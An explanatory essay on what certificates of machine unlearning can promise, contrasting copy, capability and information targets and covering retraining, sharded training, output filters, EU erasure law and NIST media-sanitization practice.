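# Destroyed copies, lost capability, limited disclosure: what a certificate of machine unlearning can promise

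## What a deletion certificate says and what machine unlearning does

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained AI model, or the system around it, so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects the model or no longer appears in its outputs. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Much of the early interest came from European privacy law, which lets people ask an organisation to delete their data. Copyright disputes and worries about dangerous knowledge in language models added to that interest later. A deletion certificate is a signed statement that a deletion has achieved a stated result. Organisations already issue such statements for discarded hard drives, but the result is much harder to define for a model.

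### One request from three people

Suppose a company adapts a language model to 1,000 documents from a university hospital, including patient files and laboratory protocols. Three people then each ask the company to "delete this from the model."

The first is a man whose file the company used without his consent. He objects to the use itself, and he wants the file deleted from the training folder, the backups and the contractor's laptop. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives him a right to erasure in specified cases. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) says this is one of the data rights people exercise most often and that it has led to many complaints.

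The second letter comes from an official worried about misuse. Some of the protocols concern a dangerous pathogen, and she wants to know whether someone with bad intentions could still get working instructions out of the model. An empty training folder does not rule this out, since the model may have learned the same chemistry and biology from textbooks. Researchers often measure progress on this kind of request with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe what WMDP measures as capability suppression. They also point out that before anyone can carry out such a request, someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step weapon instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry.

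The third letter is from a patient who fears that a stranger will type in her age and address and receive her diagnosis. Deleting her file may not prevent this. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of similar people. A user supplies some public facts about that person, and the model combines them with patterns from the similar records into an output that reveals that person's health status.

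### Three certification targets

The certification target is the state of affairs that an issuer declares in a certificate. Each of the three letters requires a different target.

The man wants a copy target: the issuer has destroyed every item on a stated inventory, or made it unreadable. With I for the inventory, the promise is

destroyed(i) for every i in I

A deletion certificate covers only the files, disks, backups and printouts listed in its inventory. It also needs to define "destroyed", because a specialist with enough time can sometimes recover data from a wiped disk. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards institute NIST, therefore defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Lawyers still dispute whether a trained model belongs in the inventory as another copy of the data.

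The official wants a capability target, meaning that a named actor A with resources R needs at least time or cost t to do task T.

cost(A, R, T) ≥ t

Each letter has to stand for something specific. For example, A might be a student with two years of university biology; R, the model's parameters, one graphics card and a search engine; T, writing a usable protocol; and t, six months of work. Someone who can only type questions into a website has a smaller R than someone who has downloaded the parameters and can train them further, so a promise about one differs from a promise about the other. None of the letters stands for a dataset, so destroying the training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for the promise to hold.

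What the patient wants is an information target: an observer with prior knowledge K learns at most ε about X from the release M.

gain(X; M | K) ≤ ε

X is the secret, her diagnosis. M is everything the company releases, which may be the model's answers, its parameters or several versions of either. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure and correction rights under the GDPR, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who can query a model both before and after an unlearning may exploit the difference, so for such an observer M includes both versions. K is in the formula because a neighbour who drove her to the clinic already knows more than a stranger does. The meaning of ε depends on how the issuer measures a gain in knowledge. One established choice is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change an output. A cruder measure is the change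 in an observer's estimate of the probability. If a stranger who knows her age and address would put the chance that she has diabetes at 10 per cent, and no amount of questioning the model moves his estimate outside the range from 9 to 11 per cent, his gain is at most one percentage point.

### The parts of a certificate

Whichever target the issuer chooses, a complete certificate includes an object, an actor or observer, an assumed level of effort, evidence, a signatory and a date. Certificates for storage media already include most of these. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) lists what to record for each device: the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method (clear, purge or destroy) and technique, the tool and its version, and how the result was verified. It also lists the name, position, contact details and signature of the person responsible,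 with the place and date. This version is the July draft, which NIST replaced with the final version in September.

The serial number on a deletion certificate identifies the object it covers. A certificate of machine unlearning can refer to either a method or a particular model file. Mercuri and colleagues define it as a set of verifiable claims that outsiders can recompute. These claims should show that the updated model contains sufficiently little information about the removed data, for any dataset and any part removed from it. Such a certificate covers an update procedure. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also considers whether the particular model a developer is about to release meets the terms. A proof about the procedure may assume ideal arithmetic, while the computer running the procedure rounds numbers.

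A disk form has no line for the actor or observer, and it only implies the effort through the choice between clearing, purging and destroying. For a model, the issuer has to state the actor or observer and the effort explicitly. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) sort evaluators by what they can access. The first kind sees only the released model's outputs or error scores. The second also has the version from before the deletion, and the third can inspect the parameters. An owner or regulator may well have both versions, but an ordinary customer does not.

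The evidence behind a certificate may be a log of destroyed disks, a mathematical proof or a test result. Mercuri and colleagues welcome measurements alongside a certificate of unlearning, but hold that measurements alone are not enough because many uses of unlearning are privacy-sensitive.

It matters who signs a deletion certificate. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines certification in its *conformity assessment* pages as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Gaia-X's glossary entry *Attestation* reserves "declaration" for a statement that a party makes about its own work, and adds that such assurances do not in themselves provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. By these definitions, a developer who signs for its own model issues a declaration, although most people would call it a certificate.

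The certificate has a date because models change. Some systems keep learning from new data after release. Grasshoff and colleagues observe that these have no final model, only a branching series of versions that each depend on all earlier training data. Actors' tools also change. A task that takes six months with one year's tools may take six weeks with the next year's, which would make the issuer's t out of date even if nobody has changed the model.

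### How records become parameters

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed rule for turning those numbers and a piece of text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Training sets the numbers. The computer takes a small batch of records, predicts each next word with the current parameters, and measures how wrong the predictions were; engineers call this error the loss. It then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and takes the next batch. With θ for the parameters, B for the batch, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one update is

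θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old); B)

The symbol ∇L stands for the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter.

This procedure explains why nobody can look up a record afterwards. Each record changes a great many parameters, and other records change those same parameters. Each gradient is also computed from the parameters as earlier batches left them, so if record 17 had been absent, all the later records would have changed the parameters somewhat differently. Subtracting record 17's own changes at the end would leave those indirect effects in place. An administrator can clear record 17 from a database because it has an address there, but Bogen and colleagues write that there is no way to cleanly identify, target and delete a specific training example in a model's parameters.

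A model's contents also differ from those of its training folder. Grasshoff and colleagues note that models have reproduced some training data word for word, while training may not store other records in the parameters at all. A model can also output personal information that was in no training record, either inferred from other data or fabricated. They conclude that the list of training records does not show what a model has stored, so anyone who wants to know must examine the model.

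### What each intervention changes

Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection for a particular purpose. Gulati and Wunder ran an experiment the same size as the hospital example. They fine-tuned two small base models, with roughly 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 records. Of these, 200 were the forget set, the records to delete, and the other 800 were the retain set. They froze each base model's parameters and trained only a small number of added ones, a common way to save memory. Six passes through the records, in batches of 32, took 186 updates.

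In notation, with θ₀ for the base model, fine-tuning produced

θ(ft) = Train(θ₀, all 1,000 records)

Fine-tuning adds the influence of new data to a model. If a company fine-tuned θ(ft) again on harmless text, some of the old behaviour might fade as the parameters moved, but the 200 records would still have helped shape the starting point for that training.

Exact retraining goes back to θ₀ and repeats the fine-tuning without the forget set:

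θ(rt) = Train(θ₀, the 800 retained records)

Retraining took 150 updates in the experiment. The forget set cannot have affected θ(rt) through fine-tuning, because the procedure never read it. But θ₀ is the same in both lines, and Gulati and Wunder state explicitly that their retraining does not address pretraining. If one of the 200 files had also been on a public web page that the base model's developer collected for pretraining, its effect on θ₀ would remain. Removing that effect by retraining would require repeating the pretraining, and Mercuri and colleagues say that training a modern model can take up to several weeks and cost up to millions of dollars.

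Some methods keep the guarantee of retraining but need less computation, because the developer prepares for deletions before training. A developer can split 1,000 records into ten groups, train a separate small model on each and combine their answers. Deleting one record then requires retraining only one of the ten models. If the 200 records are scattered over all ten groups, all ten models need retraining and the method saves less computation. A developer cannot apply this method afterwards to a model trained in the ordinary way.

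Approximate unlearning starts from θ(ft), the model trained partly on the 200 records, and adjusts it. One common method reverses the sign of the update for forget-set records, so that each step raises the loss on them. It alternates these steps with ordinary ones on the retain set to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Gulati and Wunder tried this method and two others, with at most 100 updates each. Retraining took only modestly more, at 150 updates, but the difference grows when the retain set contains millions of records.

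"Resembles a retrained model" needs care as a standard, because training involves chance. The computer shuffles the records and may start some parameters at random values, so two honest retrainings yield two different lists of numbers. Researchers therefore compare the whole range of models that each procedure could produce, with their probabilities. In the definitions that Yoon and colleagues adopt, unlearning is exact when the two distributions are identical, and approximate when the distance between them stays within a stated tolerance τ:

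distance(Unlearn(θ(ft), forget set), Train(θ₀, retain set)) ≤ τ

Whoever makes the claim chooses the distance, which may compare the models' parameters or only their behaviour. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) uses a distance from the differential-privacy literature with two parameters, ε and δ, and calls unlearning exact when both are zero.

All of this assumes a list of records to forget, but the official in the example has only a topic. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition closer to her request, the targeted removal of specific knowledge from a language model while all its other capabilities survive. Under this definition, the model must forget a set of facts, however a user phrases the question, and retain every fact that does not overlap with them. Nobody can list all the facts to retain, and there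 is no corresponding retraining run until someone decides which documents taught the model the facts to forget.

An output filter does not change the model's parameters. It is a separate program that reads the model's draft answer and blocks anything that matches a rule or looks too similar to forbidden material. An input filter does the same with the user's question. In the hospital example, the file on the company's server is still exactly θ(ft), and only the text that reaches the user changes. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues treat removing the effect of training data and suppressing outputs as different goals. Anyone who copies the parameter file gets the model without the filter. The filter also needs information about whatever it blocks. In Bogen and colleagues' example, a developer who wants to block images of Spiderman would probably have to train the filter on images of Spiderman.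 Similarly, a filter that protects 200 named patients has to hold their names in some form.

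## Working out what an unlearning claim promises

A company may announce "we have unlearned the hospital documents" whether it retrained its model, adjusted the parameters or filtered the answers. To find out which certification target the company can defend, a reader can ask what harm the deletion is meant to remedy, what single observation would prove the claim false, and whether the claim concerns past data, present outputs or future acts.

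### Harm, refutation and time

In the hospital example, the man objects to the use of his file, the patient fears disclosure and the official fears misuse. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy when the complaint is a lack of consent. In that case, it may not matter if the model can still draw inferences about the person from data that the company processed with proper consent, but such inferences are what the patient fears.

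A company has promised something only if it can name an observation that would refute its claim. Looking for that observation usually clarifies the claim more than discussing harm does, because people describe harms loosely ("privacy", "safety"). A copy claim fails if an auditor finds one listed file on a backup tape. An information claim fails if an observer of the released material learns more about the secret than the stated limit allows. That limit is often statistical, so refuting the claim may take repeated tests rather than one lucky answer. A capability claim fails if the named actor finishes the task with the stated resources in less than the stated time or cost.

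Copy claims are mostly about the past, such as which files existed on a given date or which records a training run read. Information claims are about what a release reveals now, and capability claims are about what someone will manage to do later. No kind of unlearning can take back an answer the model has already given. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) excludes from its scope whatever an adversary inferred before the deletion request, and notes that most exact and certified methods, including retraining from scratch, have the same limit.

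Suppose the company tells the official that its model "no longer knows the pathogen protocols", and as evidence offers a log showing that it deleted 40 protocols and retrained. The official is worried about future misuse, so she takes the statement as a claim about what the model can help people do. But the log would be wrong only if one of the 40 protocols were found in the new training data, so it would still be accurate if a student produced a working protocol with the model's help. The company then has to gather evidence about what such students can do, or narrow its claim to "the training run of 3 March used none of the 40 listed protocols".

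### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues give the fullest account of why such claims and their evidence don't match. (The NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper lists A. Feder Cooper first, so other authors often cite it under his name.) They trace the confusion to a change in the models. Older classifiers chose from a fixed set of answers, such as "dog" or "cat", and unlearning meant removing the influence of some training data. Generative models can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, and people began to expect unlearning to control those outputs as well.

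Removal works on discrete pieces of data, normally before training starts. Suppression works on outputs and usually targets what Bogen and colleagues call latent information, which means patterns a model has learned across many records, even if no single record contains them. They find that most unlearning methods for generative models are suppression methods. They say these arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are more like alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developer wants. They derive five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do from this distinction between removal and suppression.

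First, suppression does not replace removal. A model trained not to quote a file may still represent its contents in the parameters, and those contents may affect other answers or appear in response to an unusual prompt. If a statute requires a developer to remove a record from the training data, a method that only makes the record harder to elicit would probably not comply.

Removal does not guarantee suppression either. A developer can delete every record containing a certain phone number, and the model may still generate that number because it has learned how phone numbers look. Deciding what to delete is an underlying problem. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer could remove the copyrighted images it finds, but would probably miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. It could also remove everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and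 the human form, but it would then lose far more than it intended.

The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. The patient's diagnosis, inferred from similar people's records and a few public facts, was one example. Users can also paste the deleted material into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been unlearned. Developers commonly judge unlearning by prompting the model and checking which outputs have disappeared, so their test covers only the prompts they tried.

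A model's outputs are also distinct from how people use them. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not understand one reaction in it. An explanation of that reaction may be harmless on its own but still give this person what they need to make the molecule. That depends on what the person already knows, which the developer cannot control by changing the model.

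Finally, unlearning has side effects that nobody can fully predict. Removing one set of facts can change a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated, and suppression tends to block legitimate outputs along with forbidden ones.

These arguments rest on principle and examples, and they do not measure how often removal fails to suppress anything. The framework also has only two categories, removal and suppression, and both describe what a developer does to a model or system. A certificate needs a third category for what a person can achieve with the result. That is the official's main question, but the framework treats it only as a limit on the other two, in the mismatch between outputs and uses.

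### Where the main kinds of claim belong

For each kind of claim, the table gives the target that fits it, the observation that would refute the claim, and the larger promise people often read into it.

| Claim | Target | What would refute it | What people often read into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a model outright | Copy | A surviving parameter file or backup | Nobody can obtain an equivalent model |
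| Exact retraining | Copy, for the data that the new run read | A forget-set record in that data, or a starting point already trained on it | The model reveals nothing about the records |
| Sharded retraining | Copy, including saved intermediate versions | A reused version that had already learned from the record | The same as for exact retraining |
| Certified removal | Information | A test that tells unlearned from retrained models better than the stated limit allows | No trace of the record remains |
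| Fine-tuning that lowers the probability of the forget set | Information, for the access and prompts stated | A permitted prompt that brings out the protected material | The data have left the parameters |
| Unlearning hazardous knowledge | Capability | The named actor completes the task below the stated cost | The model contains no dangerous facts |
| Filtering data before training | Copy, for the training collection | A document in the collection that the rule should have excluded | The model cannot help with the topic |
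| Output filter | Information, through the filtered service only | A forbidden answer that passes the filter | The model has forgotten |

The simplest copy claim is that a company has deleted a whole model, a remedy regulators sometimes seek. The company lists the files, destroys them and lets someone check. Nobody can then query that model, but its deletion does not support a capability claim, because an actor can turn to another model, and a company that kept the training data can train a similar one.

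### Exact retraining as a copy claim

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses the exact standard, which requires the distribution of models after unlearning to be identical to the distribution from training without the deleted data. Nobody can check this from one parameter file, because models trained on different data may have the same parameters. The evidence is therefore the training procedure, which guarantees exact unlearning if an honest provider implements it correctly. In practice, the provider vouches for what data the new training run used and what parameters it started from, which is a copy claim about a training set.

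Bourtoule and colleagues write that retraining from scratch gives the data owner a certificate of removal, and that this conveys "a very strong notion of privacy". The privacy claim goes beyond removing a copy of the data to limiting what information is disclosed, so it needs its own evidence.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested how far deleting text from the training data prevents a model from reproducing it. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They then looked for 50-token training passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, they found 151,598 such passages. They deleted every exact match of these passages from the training data and trained a new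 model from scratch. Across model sizes, the retrained models could still complete up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages word for word.

Liu and colleagues traced some of the recited passages to near-duplicates, slightly different copies that an exact search had missed. Others were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the share that the model still recited fell to about 1 per cent. So retraining reduced what the models disclosed, and by a great deal when the deletion was broad. But a certificate that the new training run read no exact match would have been true of the model that still recited 40 per cent.

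Even when a model is correctly retrained without the deleted data, an attacker who kept the old model can learn about that data from the difference between the two versions. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) describes an attack that uses the old model to guide the exactly retrained one towards patterns in the removed data. In some cases this doubled the rate of successful extraction, and the attack also worked on a simulated set of medical diagnoses.

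The inference from exact retraining to lost capability is even weaker. Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, so a model retrained without any of the listed protocols could still help with such molecules.

### Sharded retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which splits records into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between models during training. Each shard is divided into slices. The developer trains the shard's model on slice 1 and saves the parameters, continues training on slices 1 and 2 together and saves again, and so on to the last slice. The system then combines the finished models' outputs by vote.

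Take 1,000 records in ten shards of 100, each with five slices of 20. To delete a record from slice 4 of shard 7, the developer goes back to the version of model 7 that it saved after slice 3, and repeats the training from there without the record. With S shards and R slices per shard, the greatest saving for a single request is

speed-up = (R + 1) · S / 2

In this example that is 6 × 10 / 2, or 30 times faster than retraining on everything, but only if the record was in the last slice.

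Real savings were smaller because requests accumulate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times for eight requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, 39 requests gave a speed-up of only 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too few examples. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points. Sharding stopped saving time once there were about three times as many requests as shards.

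SISA gives the same kind of certificate as exact retraining, but with a longer inventory. The setup with 20 shards and 50 slices can produce up to 1,000 saved model versions. Every version of the affected model from the deleted record's slice onwards carries some of that record's influence, so the developer has to destroy those versions as well. If the developer trained the voting rule on user data, a deletion request may apply to it too.

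Later research has extended SISA to other tasks. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to delete whole classes of images without retraining an entire network. SISA is harder to apply to text generation because majority voting suits a choice between labels. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace the vote when its models generated data, and pooled samples from all of them instead. Bogen and colleagues add that such methods remain very expensive for large generative models.

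### Claims about disclosure and ability

Certified removal, as *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) describes it, requires a procedure that takes less computation than retraining and produces a distribution of models close to the one retraining would produce. It is an information claim because this closeness limits how well someone holding the released model can tell whether the developer deleted a record or never had it. Some of the record's influence can still remain. Bourtoule and colleagues object that one such method leaves a small residue of the record and masks it with noise, whereas they want the record to contribute nothing. Because the standard is a retrained model, the certified model may also reveal whatever a retrained one would reveal through similar records.

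Fine-tuning that lowers the probability of the forget set can support an information claim if the certificate specifies the observer and the prompts. The developer has evidence that certain questions no longer produce certain text, but not that the records stopped influencing the parameters, so "removed" would be the wrong word. A lower probability for one wording also doesn't limit what a paraphrase might reveal.

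Unlearning of hazardous knowledge belongs under capability because the people who ask for it want to prevent someone from carrying out a harmful task. Companies' own definitions also specify an actor and a task. For example, Bogen and colleagues quote an OpenAI risk level at which anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat with the model's help. The usual evidence is a score on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which measures how well the model answers them and not what a student could then do. The certificate also has to state whether the actor can train the model further, because further training can restore some of the lost performance.

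A developer that filters data before training has nothing to unlearn and can certify only that the collection contained no document matching a stated rule. That rule may be a poor guide to what the model can recite. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and scrambled them, for example by replacing tokens at regular intervals, so that no version shared a run of a chosen length with the original. Models fine-tuned on these versions, usually on fewer than 1,000, could still produce the originals word for word. The alterations were deliberate, but ordinary excerpts and bad transcriptions change text in similar ways. A certificate for filtered data should therefore state the matching rule, and any promise about the topic needs a capability test.

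An output filter does not change the model, so it gives no basis for a copy claim about the training data or its influence. A certificate for the filter can cover what a person learns through the filtered service. It could also support a modest capability claim about someone who can only use that service, but not about someone who obtains the model's parameters.

### Suppression as a legal remedy

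European law already accepts suppression without deletion at the source under the heading of a right to erasure. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine must in certain cases remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the information stays on the linked page and even if its publication there is lawful. The Court's 2019 judgment in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* repeats this and bases the right on Article 17 of the GDPR.

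The 2019 dispute was about which versions of Google's search engine had to remove such links. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, had ordered Google to remove them from every version. Google removed them only from the versions for EU countries, and the CNIL fined it 100,000 euros. All versions drew their results from the same databases and index, so a link could be missing from one version's results and still appear in another's. The CJEU held that EU law did not require removal worldwide. Google had to remove the links from the versions for all member states and, where necessary, take measures to prevent users there from reaching them through a search for the name, or at least "seriously discourage" them. National authorities could still order removal everywhere after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

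The answers to the three questions make this an information target. The harm is that anyone who searches for a person's name finds an old story about them. A name search from Lyon that still showed the link would be evidence of failure, but the link's presence in the index would not. The observer is a user in the EU who searches by name, and "seriously discourage" sets a level of effort. Someone who already knows the page's address can still open it.

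Bogen and colleagues regard output suppression in AI as the closest match to this idea of being forgotten. The comparison is limited because Google was linking to pages that other people had published, whereas the hospital company collected the files itself and trained on them. The Court did not decide whether such a company may keep the data and hide the answers, and how Article 17 applies to trained models is still debated.

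### Whether one target could cover every claim

There is a good argument for using the information target in place of all three. A leftover copy harms nobody unless someone reads it, and a dangerous ability consists largely of knowing how to do something. M, the released material, would then include everything the company holds, the observer could be anyone, and the gain in knowledge would have to stay close to zero. A forgotten backup would break this limit, and so would a model that explained the protocol. Differential privacy is one way to quantify the limit. Bogen and colleagues report that some people already think training a model with differential privacy protects a person well enough to make unlearning unnecessary.

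This breaks down if the man with the file has published his medical history in a memoir. An observer who has read the memoir learns nothing more from the company's copy, so the gain is zero even if the company keeps every backup. But the company used his file without consent and still has it. Differential privacy does not help him either, because it makes each record's contribution small but not zero, as Bourtoule and colleagues argue. At ε = 0 the contribution would vanish, but the model could then learn nothing from its data.

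The official's request fails to fit for a different reason. The product of two very large primes determines both of them. Once the product is public, a machine that names the primes adds no information in the strict mathematical sense, although it may save centuries of computing. A model that turns public textbooks into a clear protocol can likewise save a student work without adding information. A defender could answer that K, the observer's prior knowledge, should include only what the student has already worked out. But what a student can work out depends on her training, tools and time, and a certificate that specifies those is a capability claim.

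Using the retrained model as a universal standard does not avoid the problem, because it leaves open what that model reveals or helps people do. A developer may also be unable to work out what the retrained model would be. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it. If the developer deletes one of those points, the new boundary may depend on points that the trained classifier did not retain. Two datasets that produce the same classifier can therefore require different ones after the same deletion. A company that destroyed its whole training set to satisfy a copy target might lack the data it needs for a later certified removal.

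## Certifying that copies have been destroyed

Of the three people who wrote to the company, the man who wants his hospital file deleted is the easiest to answer with existing practice. NIST first published its guidelines on erasing storage media in 2006, and the current edition, Revision 2, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, appeared in September 2025. It recommends that organisations run a standing programme for erasing media and refers them to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for most technical detail. A company that follows it lists the copies, chooses an erasure method for each, applies it, checks the result and records it.

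### Listing the copies

The company's first list includes only the training folder, the backups and the contractor's laptop. It will probably grow once people start looking. In the July draft of Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard list paper printouts, phones, office equipment and printer ribbons as things that can hold data.

A single drive can also hold data where its owner cannot see it. Manufacturers build in spare capacity to make drives faster and longer-lasting, so a drive with 1,024 gigabytes may offer the user only 900. The drive may still write user data anywhere in the full 1,024, and overwriting the visible 900 could leave some of that data behind. SNIA (2022), a storage industry association, gives a similarly broad scope in its slides on IEEE 2883, covering every location that holds, once held or could hold user data, and any location with data that discloses something about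 user data.

Before destroying anything, the company must check whether the law requires it to keep any of the items. US agencies, for example, may destroy federal records only under set procedures.

### Choosing a method

What counts as "destroyed" depends on who might try to recover the data, from someone with a keyboard and no special tools to a government with the most advanced laboratory techniques. NIST's three methods (clear, purge and destroy) offer different levels of protection against these attempts.

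To clear a drive, a technician overwrites every location that a user can reach, or resets the drive to its factory state if it does not allow overwriting. This protects against simple recovery through the drive's ordinary connection. Purging uses stronger techniques, such as the drive's dedicated erase command, so that even a state-of-the-art laboratory could not feasibly recover the data. The drive may still be usable afterwards. Destroying the drive, for example by melting or burning it, gives the same protection and makes it unusable.

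The required strength of the method depends on how sensitive the data is, whether the drive will be reused, and whether it will leave the organisation's control. The type of drive then determines the technique. In *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for a company that sells erasure software, Connolly quotes the final version's advice to purge rather than clear whenever possible. If a drive holds highly sensitive data and is leaving the organisation, the advice is to destroy the drive.

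Familiar techniques can fail on newer drives. Overwriting is unreliable on flash memory because the drive moves data between cells and the user cannot address all of them. Degaussing, or applying a strong magnetic field, can erase an older magnetic disk but may only damage a flash drive and leave the data in place. Some organisations used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard reject this because it adds very little protection. They also advise against shredding drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data. Modern drives store data so densely that some destructive techniques may no longer work.

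### Cryptographic erasure

A company that stores data in the cloud cannot physically destroy the provider's disks, so its only workable option may be cryptographic erasure. The company encrypts the data before storing them and later destroys the key. The encrypted data stay on the disk, but nobody can read them without the key. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk.

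The effort needed to recover the data then depends on the weaker of two things:

effort = min(strength of the key, strength of the encryption method)

A key of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker trying a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years to try half of them. If a faulty generator could produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, the same attacker could try them all in about a second. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore tell users to find out how a device generates its keys as well as which encryption method it uses.

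Cryptographic erasure is unsuitable if the company stored patient files before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether it did, because unencrypted remnants could remain. The company also has to destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup or with a third party, so it needs an inventory of keys. This is usually shorter than an inventory of files but can also be incomplete. Connolly reports that the final version adds a caution that quantum computers and other advances could make the technique insufficient for data that stay sensitive for a long time. A diagnosis may stay sensitive for the patient's whole life.

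A company that uses different keys for different data can erase some of it and keep the rest. Suppose it had encrypted each patient's file under a separate key before making any backups. It could then make the man's file unreadable on every backup tape by destroying the key to that file. Destroying the key would not affect a model already trained on the file, because the computer had to decrypt the text to train on it, and losing the key afterwards does not change the model's parameters.

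### Checking and recording the result

Revision 2 separates verification from validation. Verification establishes whether the operation ran properly. A technician checks the tool's completion status and any error messages, or inspects the remains of a destroyed drive. Validation determines whether the data are now unrecoverable at the required level of effort, and it ends in a decision to accept or reject the result.

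Jetico's *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021), a vendor's guide updated in September 2026, describes two ways to pass the first check and fail the second. The method may not work on that type of drive. For example, a technician degausses a flash drive and the machine reports no fault, but the data are still there. Or the method may work but be too weak for the data, as when a tool successfully overwrites a drive that the organisation's policy required to be destroyed.

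A success message can omit problems with an erasure. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample statement in which an imaginary manufacturer explains how its drive performs cryptographic erasure. If the drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if the rest of the operation went well. The drive also keeps its device logs. A technician who sees only "success" on the screen would not know about the defect or the retained logs.

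Validating that a drive has been cleared or purged is partly a matter of judgement. Someone considers whether the technique suited the drive, whether qualified staff used approved tools and whether they defined the target data too narrowly, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody has to read back samples from the drive unless the organisation's own rules require it, so "validated" on a certificate need not mean that a laboratory tried to recover the data and failed.

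The July draft asks for a certificate for each device, although an organisation may skip it for large numbers of devices with data of very low sensitivity. The certificate identifies the device, the method, the tool and the people responsible. It also has fields for the type of storage, the device's origin and, if known, its destination. Optional fields record how sensitive the device's contents were before and after the method was applied. According to Jetico, the template in the final version records the results of both verification and validation. The draft also makes backup information optional, but a certificate for the man should include it because he asked about backups.

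### Why the inventory is the weak point

All of this evidence concerns items on the list. The man wants the company to destroy every copy that exists. With C for the set of those copies and I again for the inventory, he also needs to know that

C ⊆ I

meaning that every existing copy is on the list. Evidence that a technician melted a listed disk does nothing to establish this. In the extreme case, a company with an empty inventory could truthfully certify that it had destroyed everything on it.

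In NIST's guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard presume that an organisation can correctly identify where its information is, and they treat that task as out of scope. They add that an organisation that has not done this will probably lose control of some media containing sensitive data. If it loses track of devices, its certificates show that it sanitized particular devices, but not whether it sanitized all the devices it should have.

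Evidence that the list is complete has to come from other records. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording when a device enters the organisation, when it leaves the place it was last used and when it arrives where it will be sanitized. If the company bought 60 drives, still uses 41 and has certificates for 17, two are missing. This count can reveal a lost drive but not a file that an employee copied to a drive the company never owned. Logs of who opened the folder may help find such copies.

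Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many copies both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 copies of the patient files and another finds 18, with 15 copies in common. Together they have found 23. The first team found 15 of the second team's 18 copies, or 83 per cent. If its 20 copies are also 83 per cent of the total, there are about 24 copies, and one is still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all copies are equally easy to find. If both teams are likely to overlook the same places, such as private laptops, the estimate will be too low.

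### The rinderpest archive at Pirbright

Scientists have also had to certify the destruction of copies outside computing. Rinderpest, a cattle disease that killed 80 to 90 per cent of animals in herds without immunity, became the second viral disease to be eradicated, after smallpox, in 2011. More than 40 laboratories in 36 countries still held samples, according to The Pirbright Institute, a British livestock disease research centre. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health approved a few secure facilities to hold the virus and encouraged other laboratories to send their stocks there.

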